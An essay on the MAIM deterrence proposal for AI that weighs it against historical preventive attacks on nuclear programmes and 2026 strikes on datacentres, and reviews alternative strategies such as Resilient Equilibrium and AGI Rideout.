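In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The United States had bombed three Iranian nuclear sites three months earlier, and it has since gone to war with Iran again. Governments have attacked one another's nuclear facilities since 1942, and these attacks are the best available evidence of what happens when a state disables a capability that its rival is still building. The targeted countries did not yet have nuclear weapons, so the attackers did not have to defeat a nuclear attack.

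### Osirak, 1981

Iraq wanted a French reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to supply a research reactor much less suited to making plutonium. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, describes how Israel began with covert sabotage. In April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a French plant near Toulouse, damaging the reactor cores that France was about to ship. They may also have murdered three engineers working for the Iraqi programme. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor, known as Osirak, before it started running. The raid lasted less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

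Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the raid on Iraq's reactor, Saddam Hussein would have built "three, four, five bombs" and another Holocaust would have followed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), notes that defenders of the raid called it preemptive, which would have made it lawful. But strategists would call it preventive, because Iraq had no bomb and the reactor had never operated.

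In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay to Iraq's programme at up to 15 years. The true delay depends on how fast the reactor could have produced plutonium. Reiter collected estimates of this rate, which differ by a factor of eight. Even the most compact bomb design needs about 5 kg of plutonium.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
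| Israel | 8 kg | under 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service was even more sceptical, estimating that producing enough material for one warhead would most likely take 10 to 30 years. The government that bombed the reactor gave the highest estimate.

Iraq would also have had to hide plutonium production from the French technicians who were on the site every day. Making enough for one bomb would have meant moving heavy radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, and it would have used up extra fuel, which only France supplied. Reiter concludes that France would have noticed and cut off the fuel, so the raid prevented very little.

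Scholars doubt the raid's success mainly because of what Iraq did next. Saddam released his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and told him Iraq needed something to deter Israel. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while its engineers worked elsewhere on enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. Soviet intelligence officers taught them to scatter and disguise their buildings.

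Jeremy Tamsett gives the best defence of the Osirak raid, in an argument that Reiter sets out and disputes. Tamsett points out that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War interrupted its programme in 1991, because enriching uranium proved much harder than making plutonium in a purchased reactor. Reiter answers that Osirak would not have supplied the plutonium, and that Iraq had not solved the bomb-design problems it would have faced with either material. Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

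Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed. This conflicts with Reiter's statement that Saddam ordered a bomb in December 1979, before the attack. Reiter's source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom former colleagues and a weapons inspector accused of exaggerating, so Braut-Hegghammer's version looks more reliable. If she is right, Israel reduced Iraq's chance of building a bomb but greatly increased the value Saddam placed on having one.

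### Syria, 2007

Israel's attack on Syria had a better result. Syria was building a reactor with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert. In 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused. He explained in his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, that attacking a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel destroyed the reactor that September, before it was working.

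Israel's attack on Syria's reactor caused little blowback. Few governments condemned it, and Syria never rebuilt the reactor. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Israel said nothing in public, and Syria also had a reason to keep quiet, because admitting what Israel had hit would have meant admitting to building it.

Israel's strike on al-Kibar in Syria is the clearest case of a single attack ending a nuclear programme. Israel made no public threat that Syria could have heeded, so it is not a case of deterrence. Recovery was also harder for Syria than for Iraq. Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state with very little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and may struggle to find a foreign supplier willing to try again.

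### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the closest nuclear precedent for corrupting an AI training run. The American and Israeli software interfered with the centrifuge controls at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, and damaged the machines while operators' screens showed normal readings. At the 11% loss rate Abecassis gives, a plant with 9,000 centrifuges would lose about 1,000, which Iran could replace.

Neither government announced or justified the operation. This is common, according to Horschig's *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye*, a dataset of preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023. She finds that such attacks have become more frequent overall, though few countries have openly admitted to carrying them out.

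Stuxnet could not deter anyone while Iranian engineers still blamed their own equipment for the failures. Iran kept enriching uranium after they learned the cause. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% needed for a weapon.

### Iran since June 2025

The attacks on Iran are the most direct test of the comparison because Hendrycks and Khoja chose that example. On 12 June 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, declared that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by failing since 2019 to account for undeclared nuclear material. Israel bombed Iran from the next day until 24 June, and the United States struck three sites on 22 June. These dates come from the IAEA report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*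 (2026).

Donald Trump has long insisted that the American strikes were meant to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. Iran has always denied wanting one. The IAEA and Western governments say that it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran's Mehr News calls the strikes illegal in *IAEA issues new report on Iran's nuclear program*. Nobody claimed that Iran had a bomb ready to use in 2025, so the strikes were preventive, though Hendrycks and Khoja call the American effort "preemption".

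According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the bombing destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which inspectors had never seen and had planned to visit on 13 June, the day the attack began. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme.

The attacks on Iran's nuclear programme also deprived outsiders of most of their information about it. Before the war, inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The IAEA withdrew them for safety at the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The two sides signed a new inspection agreement in Cairo in September, but Iran declared it void on 20 November.

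By late February 2026 the agency was relying on commercial satellite pictures. They showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February without reaching a deal. Two days later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again and hit more nuclear facilities.

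The heaviest fighting died down in April, but the war has no settlement. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. As of the November report, inspectors had returned to the Bushehr power station but to none of the bombed sites. The Business Times, in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, reports that inspectors cannot locate the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for up to ten bombs, or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in June that most people believed the highly enriched uranium was still near Isfahan, while Trump says the strikes destroyed it.

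Without inspectors, nobody outside Iran can say how many years the attacks set the programme back. Iran needs working centrifuges to turn its stockpile into weapons, so the delay may be long. The IAEA's report does not show that Iran has diverted any uranium to a bomb. But the two countries that bombed the programme in 2025 thought they had to bomb it again eight months later, with less information than they had the first time.

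This matters for MAIM because its authors rely on inspections to make the threat of sabotage precise. Iran now argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Both rounds of bombing did follow IAEA findings. A government that expects inspections to supply a rival with reasons and targets for an attack will want to keep the inspectors out. (Iran's cooperation had been incomplete for years before the bombing, so the strikes are not the only cause.)

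### China, 1960–64

In the early 1960s, American officials expected China to become the fifth nuclear power. President Kennedy's government considered using Taiwanese saboteurs, and even tactical nuclear weapons, to destroy key Chinese nuclear plants, but held back. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) write in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that Kennedy feared China's ideology and form of government would make it more aggressive once it had the bomb.

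The United States did not attack China's nuclear programme, partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. China has never used a nuclear weapon in war. The Soviet Union also considered bombing Chinese nuclear facilities during a border crisis in 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons, but decided against it.

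Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an unassailable advantage. In the 1960s, the United States came close to acting against China's nuclear programme, but then learned to live with the Chinese bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly answer that a few Chinese bombs left American power almost intact, whereas a superintelligence might not. But officials at the time could not be certain of that outcome, and some of them regarded a Chinese bomb much as MAIM's proponents regard a rival's superintelligence.

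### Comparing the cases

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. The cases include Indian plans in the 1980s to bomb the Pakistani enrichment plant at Kahuta, which Indira Gandhi approved and then called off at the last minute. Their statistical analysis found that an attack, or a plan for one, was much more likely when the two countries had a history of violent conflict or the target was highly authoritarian. According to the replication record for the 2010 journal version, an independent team reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases.

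They also found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation generally did not deter states from attacking. States that felt threatened enough accepted serious consequences. That supports Hendrycks and Khoja's expectation that governments would act against a superintelligence project. But the study covers attacks on countries without nuclear weapons, whose retaliation was bound to be limited.

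A second study, *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011), examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 worked, comparing those in peacetime with those during a war. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. The wartime attacks were less effective, because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where to aim. In 1991, American aircraft flew over Iraq for weeks but left some nuclear facilities untouched, partly because the United States did not know they existed.

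In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes on nuclear programmes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. The finding about peacetime delay therefore rests on very few cases, and the scholars who know one of them best disagree about it. Fuhrmann and Kreps think both raids benefited because the target had concentrated its work at a single site, the attacker knew where it was, and the programme depended on foreign suppliers who might withdraw, as France did when it declined to rebuild Osirak after 1981. They doubted that a strike on Iran would do as well, since Iran had scattered its facilities and trained enough people to replace them.

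They also thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. The two countries exchanged missile strikes in 2024, so the 2025 attack fits their theory that past fighting makes such attacks more likely, though it counts against their forecast.

*Attacking the Atom* also finds that successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is when international law gives them the least support. Braut-Hegghammer similarly argues that a strike may discourage a state that has barely begun, has mixed effects on one halfway there, and may speed up one that has already mastered the whole process. These findings count against MAIM's proposed trigger, a fully automated research effort, which would come when the rival already had nearly everything it needed. The nuclear record favours the much earlier trigger that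 Abecassis prefers.

### Programmes that fear may have stopped

These findings all come from cases in which someone attacked a nuclear programme or planned to. If a government drops a weapons programme because it expects an attack, there is no raid to study and often no public record of the decision. Debs and Monteiro's model predicts that a government will drop its programme for this reason whenever a rival can see clearly what it is building.

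Counting raids on nuclear programmes can understate the effect of the threat of attack, because the count leaves out governments that gave up the bomb out of fear. Suppose that fifteen governments want a bomb. Twelve give up because they fear an attack, and three carry on until someone bombs them, after which one abandons its programme. A historian who counted the raids would find one success in three, even though the threat had deterred twelve of the fifteen governments.

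The record of strikes can also overstate the value of carrying out an attack, since attackers choose the targets they think they can destroy. Osirak and al-Kibar each stood alone in a known place. If Israel had attacked programmes at random, its results would probably have been worse. The record also leaves out the cases where the threat of attack deterred a programme, which hides the value of threatening an attack.

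Fear of attack may have kept some countries from building nuclear weapons, a success that would be hard to observe. *Almost nuclear* (2015) counts 31 countries that became capable of building them between 1939 and 2012, and only about ten have done so. But fear of attack can explain only part of the difference. Fuhrmann notes that all the strikes on countries without nuclear weapons had undemocratic targets, although Australia and other democracies also considered building a bomb. Australia had no reason to expect an air raid. To separate such states from those with reason to fear an attack, *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) identifies the adversaries most likely to consider a preventive attack on each potential nuclear power. This at least brings countries that were never bombed into the comparison.

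Individual cases suggest that the threat of force can restrain a nuclear programme. Iran's organised weapons programme ended in 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction, and Libya agreed to give up its programme that December. Fear of attack may have influenced both decisions, but inspectors had also begun to uncover Iran's secret work, and Libya wanted an end to sanctions. North Korea froze its plutonium production in 1994 after the United States had prepared, in Defense Secretary William Perry's words, "to risk a war to stop it". North Korea also received a deal in return, and the freeze did not last.

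In each of these cases the danger was a full-scale war, so they are weak evidence of whether the prospect of sabotaged centrifuges would have been enough to deter.

### Attacks on datacentres in 2026

Before 2026, no country had deliberately attacked commercial datacentres in wartime, so nobody could say how a state would respond to bombs on its own. The first such attack came on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones struck two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, according to Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026). A drone also landed near a third facility, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to Amazon's statement in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

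Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that the datacentres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work, according to an article from Georgia Tech. Iran did not say that it wanted to stop AI development. The American military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but it has not said whether the strikes affected that use. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) comes closest to a reading that fits MAIM. Soliman thinks Iran meant to create doubt about the Emirates' plans to build AI infrastructure, and that it failed. Even on his account, Iran was trying to scare off investment, not to stop a dangerous AI project.

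In October Ukrainian drones hit three datacentres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. They later hit one that Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, was still building. The Yandex sites housed three supercomputers with American Nvidia chips. Mint's *Decoded* describes the Yandex strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian facilities, and their long-term effect on Russian AI as uncertain.

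Both campaigns show how attacks affect this kind of target, though neither was an attempt at MAIM. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only at two of the damaged sites. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies. An AI developer that kept a copy of its model in another country could do the same, whereas Iraq had no second reactor like Osirak to use instead.

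Computing hardware is harder to replace than software, especially for a country that cannot buy it freely. Sanctions make it difficult for Russia to obtain more advanced chips, so Yandex is in a position similar to Iraq's after France refused to rebuild its reactor. An attack on a Chinese datacentre might do lasting harm for the same reason. American companies could reorder more easily, and they already spread their work over many sites. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that sabotage is feasible today partly because training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips, and that this could change.

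Governments ran the nuclear programmes at Osirak, al-Kibar and Natanz, and could decide to stop them. Amazon, by contrast, is an American company that was serving Emirati banks, shops and taxi apps when Iran struck it. Neither its managers nor its customers could have ended the war by changing what they did, and much of the harm fell on people with no part in it. A threat against a private AI laboratory would have to work through a government that may not control the laboratory's research, or know much about it.

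The largest difference between these cases and AI is that the leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. American officials considered bombing the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Soviet officials considered bombing China in 1969, but neither country attacked. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the Gulf War, but they missed. Ukraine's drones reached datacentres inside Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Russia had invaded Ukraine more than four years earlier, whereas a state that bombed a rival's datacentres in peacetime would be starting a war.

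## Whether sabotage inherits the stability claimed for denial

A state that disabled a rival's datacentres in peacetime might start a war, yet Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as potentially stable. A deterrent relationship is stable when neither side has much reason to strike first, even in a crisis. Strategists often expect denial to be more stable than punishment. David Abecassis repeats this view in his essay on MAIM, which drew on Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence* (2018). If sabotage is a form of denial, it may seem that sabotage should also be more stable than punishment.

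### Reasons for denial's reputation

Denial's reputation for stability comes from ordinary defences. An enemy can see most of a fortified frontier before deciding whether to attack, so it is less likely to misjudge its chances. The defender uses force only after an attack has begun, so it can wait during a crisis without losing anything. The fighting also takes place mainly on the defender's territory, so it is less likely to lead to a wider war than bombing the enemy's homeland would be.

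Karl Mueller of RAND gives two further reasons in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, where he considers how a state could protect its own AI projects from attack. Protective measures are mostly unconditional, so they work even on an enemy that doubts the state's threats. They also give the state little power to attack anyone else. Punishment requires forces that can hurt the other country, and such forces make that country insecure whatever their owner intends. Mueller thinks "defensive deterrence" would be a better name for deterrence by denial.

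These are deductions about how defences ought to work, and there is little evidence for them. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, contributors to *Deterrence by Denial*, the 2021 collection edited by Alex Wilner and Andreas Wenger, often leave unclear who is deterring whom, from what, and when the deterrence starts or ends. This limits the collection's value as evidence. The claim that denial is more stable therefore holds at most where the properties it depends on are present.

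### Secrecy, haste and the rival's homeland

Sabotage lacks the first property because the best tools for it are secret. Martin Libicki argues in his chapter of the 2021 collection that opponents in cyberspace have trouble knowing each other's capabilities. An attacker can find out whether a target is impenetrable only by trying to penetrate it, and even then may not know whether the attack worked.

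Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in this uncertainty. Training runs often fail without any interference, so a saboteur can pass off an attack as an ordinary failure and avoid a diplomatic crisis. They recommend that states develop more such attacks. But they also write that each side's readiness to sabotage the other's AI projects must be "common knowledge", so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly.

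A government can know in general that its rival has capable hackers, and that may be enough to worry it, but it can't inspect their tools as it could inspect a line of bunkers. If any failed training run could be the work of a foreign power, some accidental failures will look like sabotage, and a government that believes it has been attacked may retaliate in kind.

The saboteur also has to act before the rival finishes. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr predicted that each side would watch the other's research with near paranoia, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr quotes. The faster a recursion went, the less time a government would have to check doubtful intelligence before it lost its chance to act.

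Nearly all the targets are in the rival's homeland. To limit the harm this could do, Hendrycks and colleagues advise building datacentres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. This would save lives if anyone carried out the threat. They also think that missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. But their example of an escalation ladder puts cyberattacks on the power plants that supply datacentres just one step below missile strikes. A nuclear-armed government whose power plants were failing might not know that the attacker meant to stop there.

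### Why MAIM treats protection as provocative

In Snyder's sense of denial, a state deters by strengthening itself, whereas deterrence under MAIM requires the rival's AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage. If every country could protect its AI projects completely, none could credibly threaten to sabotage another's.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend this arrangement by comparing it to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union had realised that good missile defences could upset the balance between them, because a country that expected to shoot down most of the missiles fired in retaliation might risk striking first. The two countries therefore agreed to limit their defences and remain vulnerable to each other's missiles.

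The MAIM authors think that fortifying an AI project would mostly fail anyway. Datacentres above ground cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. An underground site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult, and adding many more chips later would be even harder. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

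Even so, a rumour of fortification might frighten a rival into attacking before the work was finished. The paper therefore calls for formal understandings that nobody will fortify. It treats protection much as strategists treat a new offensive weapon, as something that could provoke a preemptive attack.

The comparison with the ABM Treaty omits that the superpowers protected their missiles, though they left their cities exposed. They put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines that the other side could not find, and the treaty allowed each country to defend one field of missile silos. A country that struck first would thus have failed to disarm its enemy and lost its own cities in retaliation.

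An advanced AI project is more like a missile under construction than a city, and MAIM leaves it exposed. Nuclear strategists worried about exposed weapons because such weapons give an enemy a reason to strike and their owner a reason to use them quickly. The owner of an exposed AI project would have a similar reason to finish quickly or hide the work. Defenders of MAIM could answer that it is meant to stop the weapon from being finished, whereas the superpowers were trying to live with weapons they already had. That is a fair answer, but it makes the treaty a poor precedent for MAIM.

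Their advice on security also has conflicting effects. They want AI companies to guard their model weights, the files that contain a trained AI, so that terrorists cannot steal them. Much of the security that keeps out terrorists would also hinder a foreign intelligence agency. A company could guard the weights closely and leave its power supply exposed, but a rival would then have fewer covert ways to interfere and more reason to use open force.

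Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give a similar warning in *Against racing to AGI*, where AGI means AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They expect security to improve as the stakes rise, partly because a leading project could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix its own software flaws. Better surveillance would also make it harder to place a saboteur inside the project. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, a state could enforce MAIM only by threatening to fire missiles, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation".

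They imagine a government that wrongly believes its rival is training a record-breaking AI in a particular datacentre, perhaps because the rival has begun to conceal its work. To uphold deterrence, the government considers a missile strike that would risk nuclear war. This could happen even if security kept out only some countries' hackers, because those countries would see few other ways to protect themselves.

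AI projects could become harder to sabotage even if nobody meant to defy MAIM, because companies have good commercial reasons to protect themselves from thieves. Mueller adds that deliberately keeping American AI vulnerable would be difficult, because the industry is large, has spare capacity in many places and belongs mostly to private firms. He also points out that nuclear vulnerability had far more to do with the physics of missile defence than with any American willingness to accept it. It lasted because neither superpower could have escaped it, whereas AI projects might find ways to protect themselves.

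### When exposure would make both sides safer

Whether mutual exposure to sabotage is desirable depends on how dangerous the projects are. In the simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China play a single round of a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each country does better by choosing sabotage, whatever its rival does, so both choose it.

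Suppose, for example, that each state's project is worth 100 to its owner and does harm worth 60 to the other state. Sabotage lowers the attacker's payoff by 10 and always works against an exposed project. If neither state attacks, each ends up with 40. A state that attacks alone ends up with 90 and leaves the other at −60. Each state does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up at −10.

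If both states protect their projects so well that sabotage works only one time in ten, an attack averts an expected loss of 6, but the attacker still loses 10 by carrying it out. So neither state attacks, and each keeps its 40.

The result is different if each project does harm worth 1,000. Attacking even a protected project then reduces the expected harm by 100, so both states attack. Most attacks fail, so both projects usually go ahead, and each state's expected payoff is −820.

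| Harm each project does to the other state | Both projects exposed | Both projects protected |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | both attack, −10 each | neither attacks, 40 each |
| 1,000 | both attack, −10 each | both attack, −820 each |

When the harm is moderate, protecting the projects is better for both states. When the harm is extreme, both are safer with their projects exposed, as MAIM's proponents argue, although they would do better still if neither built anything. The example leaves out the risk that an attack starts a war, which MAIM's critics fear most. It also assumes that a project does the same harm whether or not the other state has one. Two evenly matched projects might stop either country from dominating the other, so the larger figure fits an accident with uncontrolled AI better than a bid for power.

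### Mazarr's inversion argument and the reply

Mazarr writes that MAIM inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction, by which he means the logic of the secure second strike. Each superpower kept enough well-protected nuclear weapons to devastate the other even after the worst possible attack. Since a first strike could not prevent retaliation, neither country gained much by moving first. Mazarr admits that both experimented with weapons and plans for winning a nuclear war, but he thinks their senior leaders always understood that large nuclear strikes would be futile.

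Under MAIM, the first strike is supposed to succeed. A state that disables its rival's AI project first may keep its own and gain a lead. The more effective sabotage is, the greater the advantage of going first. This is awkward for MAIM's defenders, because sabotage must also be effective for the threat of it to deter.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they used mutual assured destruction only as a teaching device and that their case rests on features specific to AI. They note that nuclear deterrence survived even when its assumptions, including rational leaders and secure second strikes, were strained. The original paper adds that MAIM would exist alongside mutual assured destruction. A state considering missile strikes on foreign datacentres would still fear nuclear retaliation, so nuclear deterrence would apply to the most violent part of the escalation ladder.

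MAIM's proponents mainly reply, as they do to most critics, that the danger comes from the race itself and that MAIM's escalation ladder, talks and inspections would make mistaken attacks less likely.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare possible inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. They also suggest using AI inspectors that would examine the code inside a datacentre and report only whether it complied with the agreed limits. This could perhaps protect valuable secrets that a human inspector might learn.

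The prisoner's dilemma above supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view of where the danger comes from, because both states choose sabotage purely for what they stand to gain. But Mazarr, like them, wants transparency and better intelligence, so the two sides agree on much of the remedy. They disagree about whether the threat of sabotage helps bring it about.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will be slow to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that a credible threat would give them one. Mazarr endorses the opposite view, that threats encourage secrecy and an arms race. Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors to its bombed nuclear sites supports his view, but Iran was reacting to past attacks, and a threat not yet carried out might produce more cooperation.

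Inspections also become less useful as AGI gets closer, according to RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*. In its model, two states first choose how closely to supervise their own AI industries. Then, in each period until one of them reaches AGI, each decides whether to comply with an agreement to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that catches its rival cheating has plenty of time to punish it when AGI is far off, but little when AGI seems near, so the threat of punishment becomes a weaker deterrent. A state also has no way to prove that it is complying if it cannot see what its own AI industry is doing.

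Mazarr's proposed pledges would suffer from this problem at least as much as MAIM's inspections. A saboteur can stop a cheater directly instead of relying on penalties that take years to hurt, but it must first detect the cheating, just when the cheater has the most reason to hide it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that MAIM works only if the important governments already believe in it. A leader who doubts that superintelligence is dangerous, or doubts that anyone else thinks so, has no reason to expect an attack and may provoke one by accident. They also expect the standoff to be temporary, because chips and algorithms would keep improving until a developer could reach the forbidden capabilities without a huge datacentre. Unless governments used the interval to reduce the threats they posed to one another, the standoff might end in the same confrontation with fewer visible targets.

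Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when nobody knows how far anyone else has got. A fast and open race might then be safer than a slow and secretive one. If she is right, postponing superintelligence would prolong the danger unless the inspections worked. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is itself dangerous, because competitors cut corners on safety.

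Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence. They think that both deterrence and racing increase the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot say which increases it more.

### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr offers an alternative that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He expects a long series of separate dangers from AI, such as an engineered pathogen or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, many of which would not come from a rival government at all. Threatening to disable another country's datacentres would do little about those. His strategy has four parts:

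1. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. They reassure each other through greater transparency, work together against shared dangers such as terrorist use of AI to make biological weapons, and show restraint in using new AI capabilities.
2. Each country learns as much as it can about AI development elsewhere. It watches for accidents and misuse, notes which fields are advancing fastest, and becomes able to identify the source of an attack.
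3. The United States keeps investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind.
4. The country makes itself harder to hurt. It disperses, conceals and defends its AI infrastructure, improves cybersecurity, trains its population, and prepares essential services to keep running in a damaged state.

The fourth part matters most to Mazarr, and it is denial in Snyder's sense. It would make a strike on American AI fail, because enough of the industry would survive. It would also reduce what an enemy could achieve by using advanced AI against power grids or communications. Mazarr adds punishment by having the United States keep many ways to retaliate. An attacker would then expect to gain little and have much to fear from retaliation, as under mutual assured destruction.

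China could adopt the same measures without making the United States less safe from attack. Putting a Chinese datacentre inside a mountain would not in itself endanger Americans, though the AI trained there might. This is the main advantage of the plan over MAIM, in which each country's security depends on the other's vulnerability.

Some of the parts work against each other. Hiding AI infrastructure makes it harder to attack, but also harder for a rival to monitor, which weakens the reassurance in the first part. Mueller argues more generally that no state can maximise both the protection that deters and the vulnerability that reassures. The third part could also produce the race that the first is supposed to calm, if both countries tried to avoid falling behind and neither knew how far along the other was. Mazarr himself concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for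 promises alone to solve the problem.

### Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller call their strategy AGI Rideout. It is meant to help the United States survive the transition to advanced AI whoever leads it, not to win the race or slow it down. Like Mazarr, they look back to the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry. Their plan is mainly to make the American AI industry resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons quickly enough that they don't lead to aggression.

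Mueller had set out the first part in more detail in 2025. A country can intercept attacks, conceal or disguise its facilities, harden them, and keep enough spare capacity, at home or in allied countries, to recover from damage. The right measures depend on the target. Concrete can protect a datacentre from missiles, but not from hackers or bribed employees.

For the second part, Frelinger and Mueller propose two new American institutions, a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, according to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog critique. The two would coordinate through the Pentagon's existing Strategic Capabilities Office. The intelligence centre would monitor foreign AI development and look for uses that threaten to upset the military balance.

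Suppose China used AI to design a drone swarm that could overwhelm American air defences. The intelligence centre would try to detect the tests, and American engineers would then develop a way to jam or shoot down the drones. If they succeeded, China would gain less from using the swarm. If China attacked American datacentres instead, the surviving ones would keep running. In both cases the United States would make the attack fail without using force first.

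The anonymous critic sees a contradiction in Frelinger and Mueller's argument. They doubt that governments could tell when a rival was nearing AGI, yet they expect an intelligence agency to spot dangerous uses of AI in time to counter them. The two tasks do differ, at least for physical weapons, because someone has to build and test a drone swarm, usually outdoors, while a recursion can take place inside an ordinary datacentre. The objection is stronger for cyberweapons, which a state might develop and use without any activity visible to satellites.

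Resilience also costs money and may slow research. The critic doubts that the strategy is as cheap as Frelinger and Mueller suggest, or that China would see it as harmless. Beijing might see hardened American datacentres as preparation for a technological breakout, which is how Hendrycks and Khoja say states should interpret such hardening. An AI industry has many weak points, and Mueller notes that protecting most of them may achieve little if an enemy can attack the rest.

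He identifies a further limit to denial, which is that it may not deter cheap attacks. Suppose a cyberattack costs the attacker 1 and would avert harm worth 1,000 if it worked. The attack is worth attempting whenever it has more than a 0.1% chance of success. Good defences might stop nearly every attempt without discouraging anyone from trying. In Snyder's terms, they would provide defence but little deterrence. That would still be useful, but the United States would have to expect constant attacks and avoid treating each one as the start of a war.

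RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview with Frelinger and Mueller, returns to Mueller's point that leaders' expectations about AGI can be dangerous even if they are wrong. He had earlier advised the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for it, though he recognised that companies seeking investment have good reasons to exaggerate.

### If a rival pulls far ahead or loses control

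Both alternatives assume that a country can recover from an attack, study the new weapon and respond before the next attack. The anonymous critic objects that this may be impossible if AI starts improving itself. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that even a tenfold speed-up could compress ten years of AI development into one. At that pace, if the United States needed two years to field a countermeasure, its rival would have made another twenty years' worth of progress.

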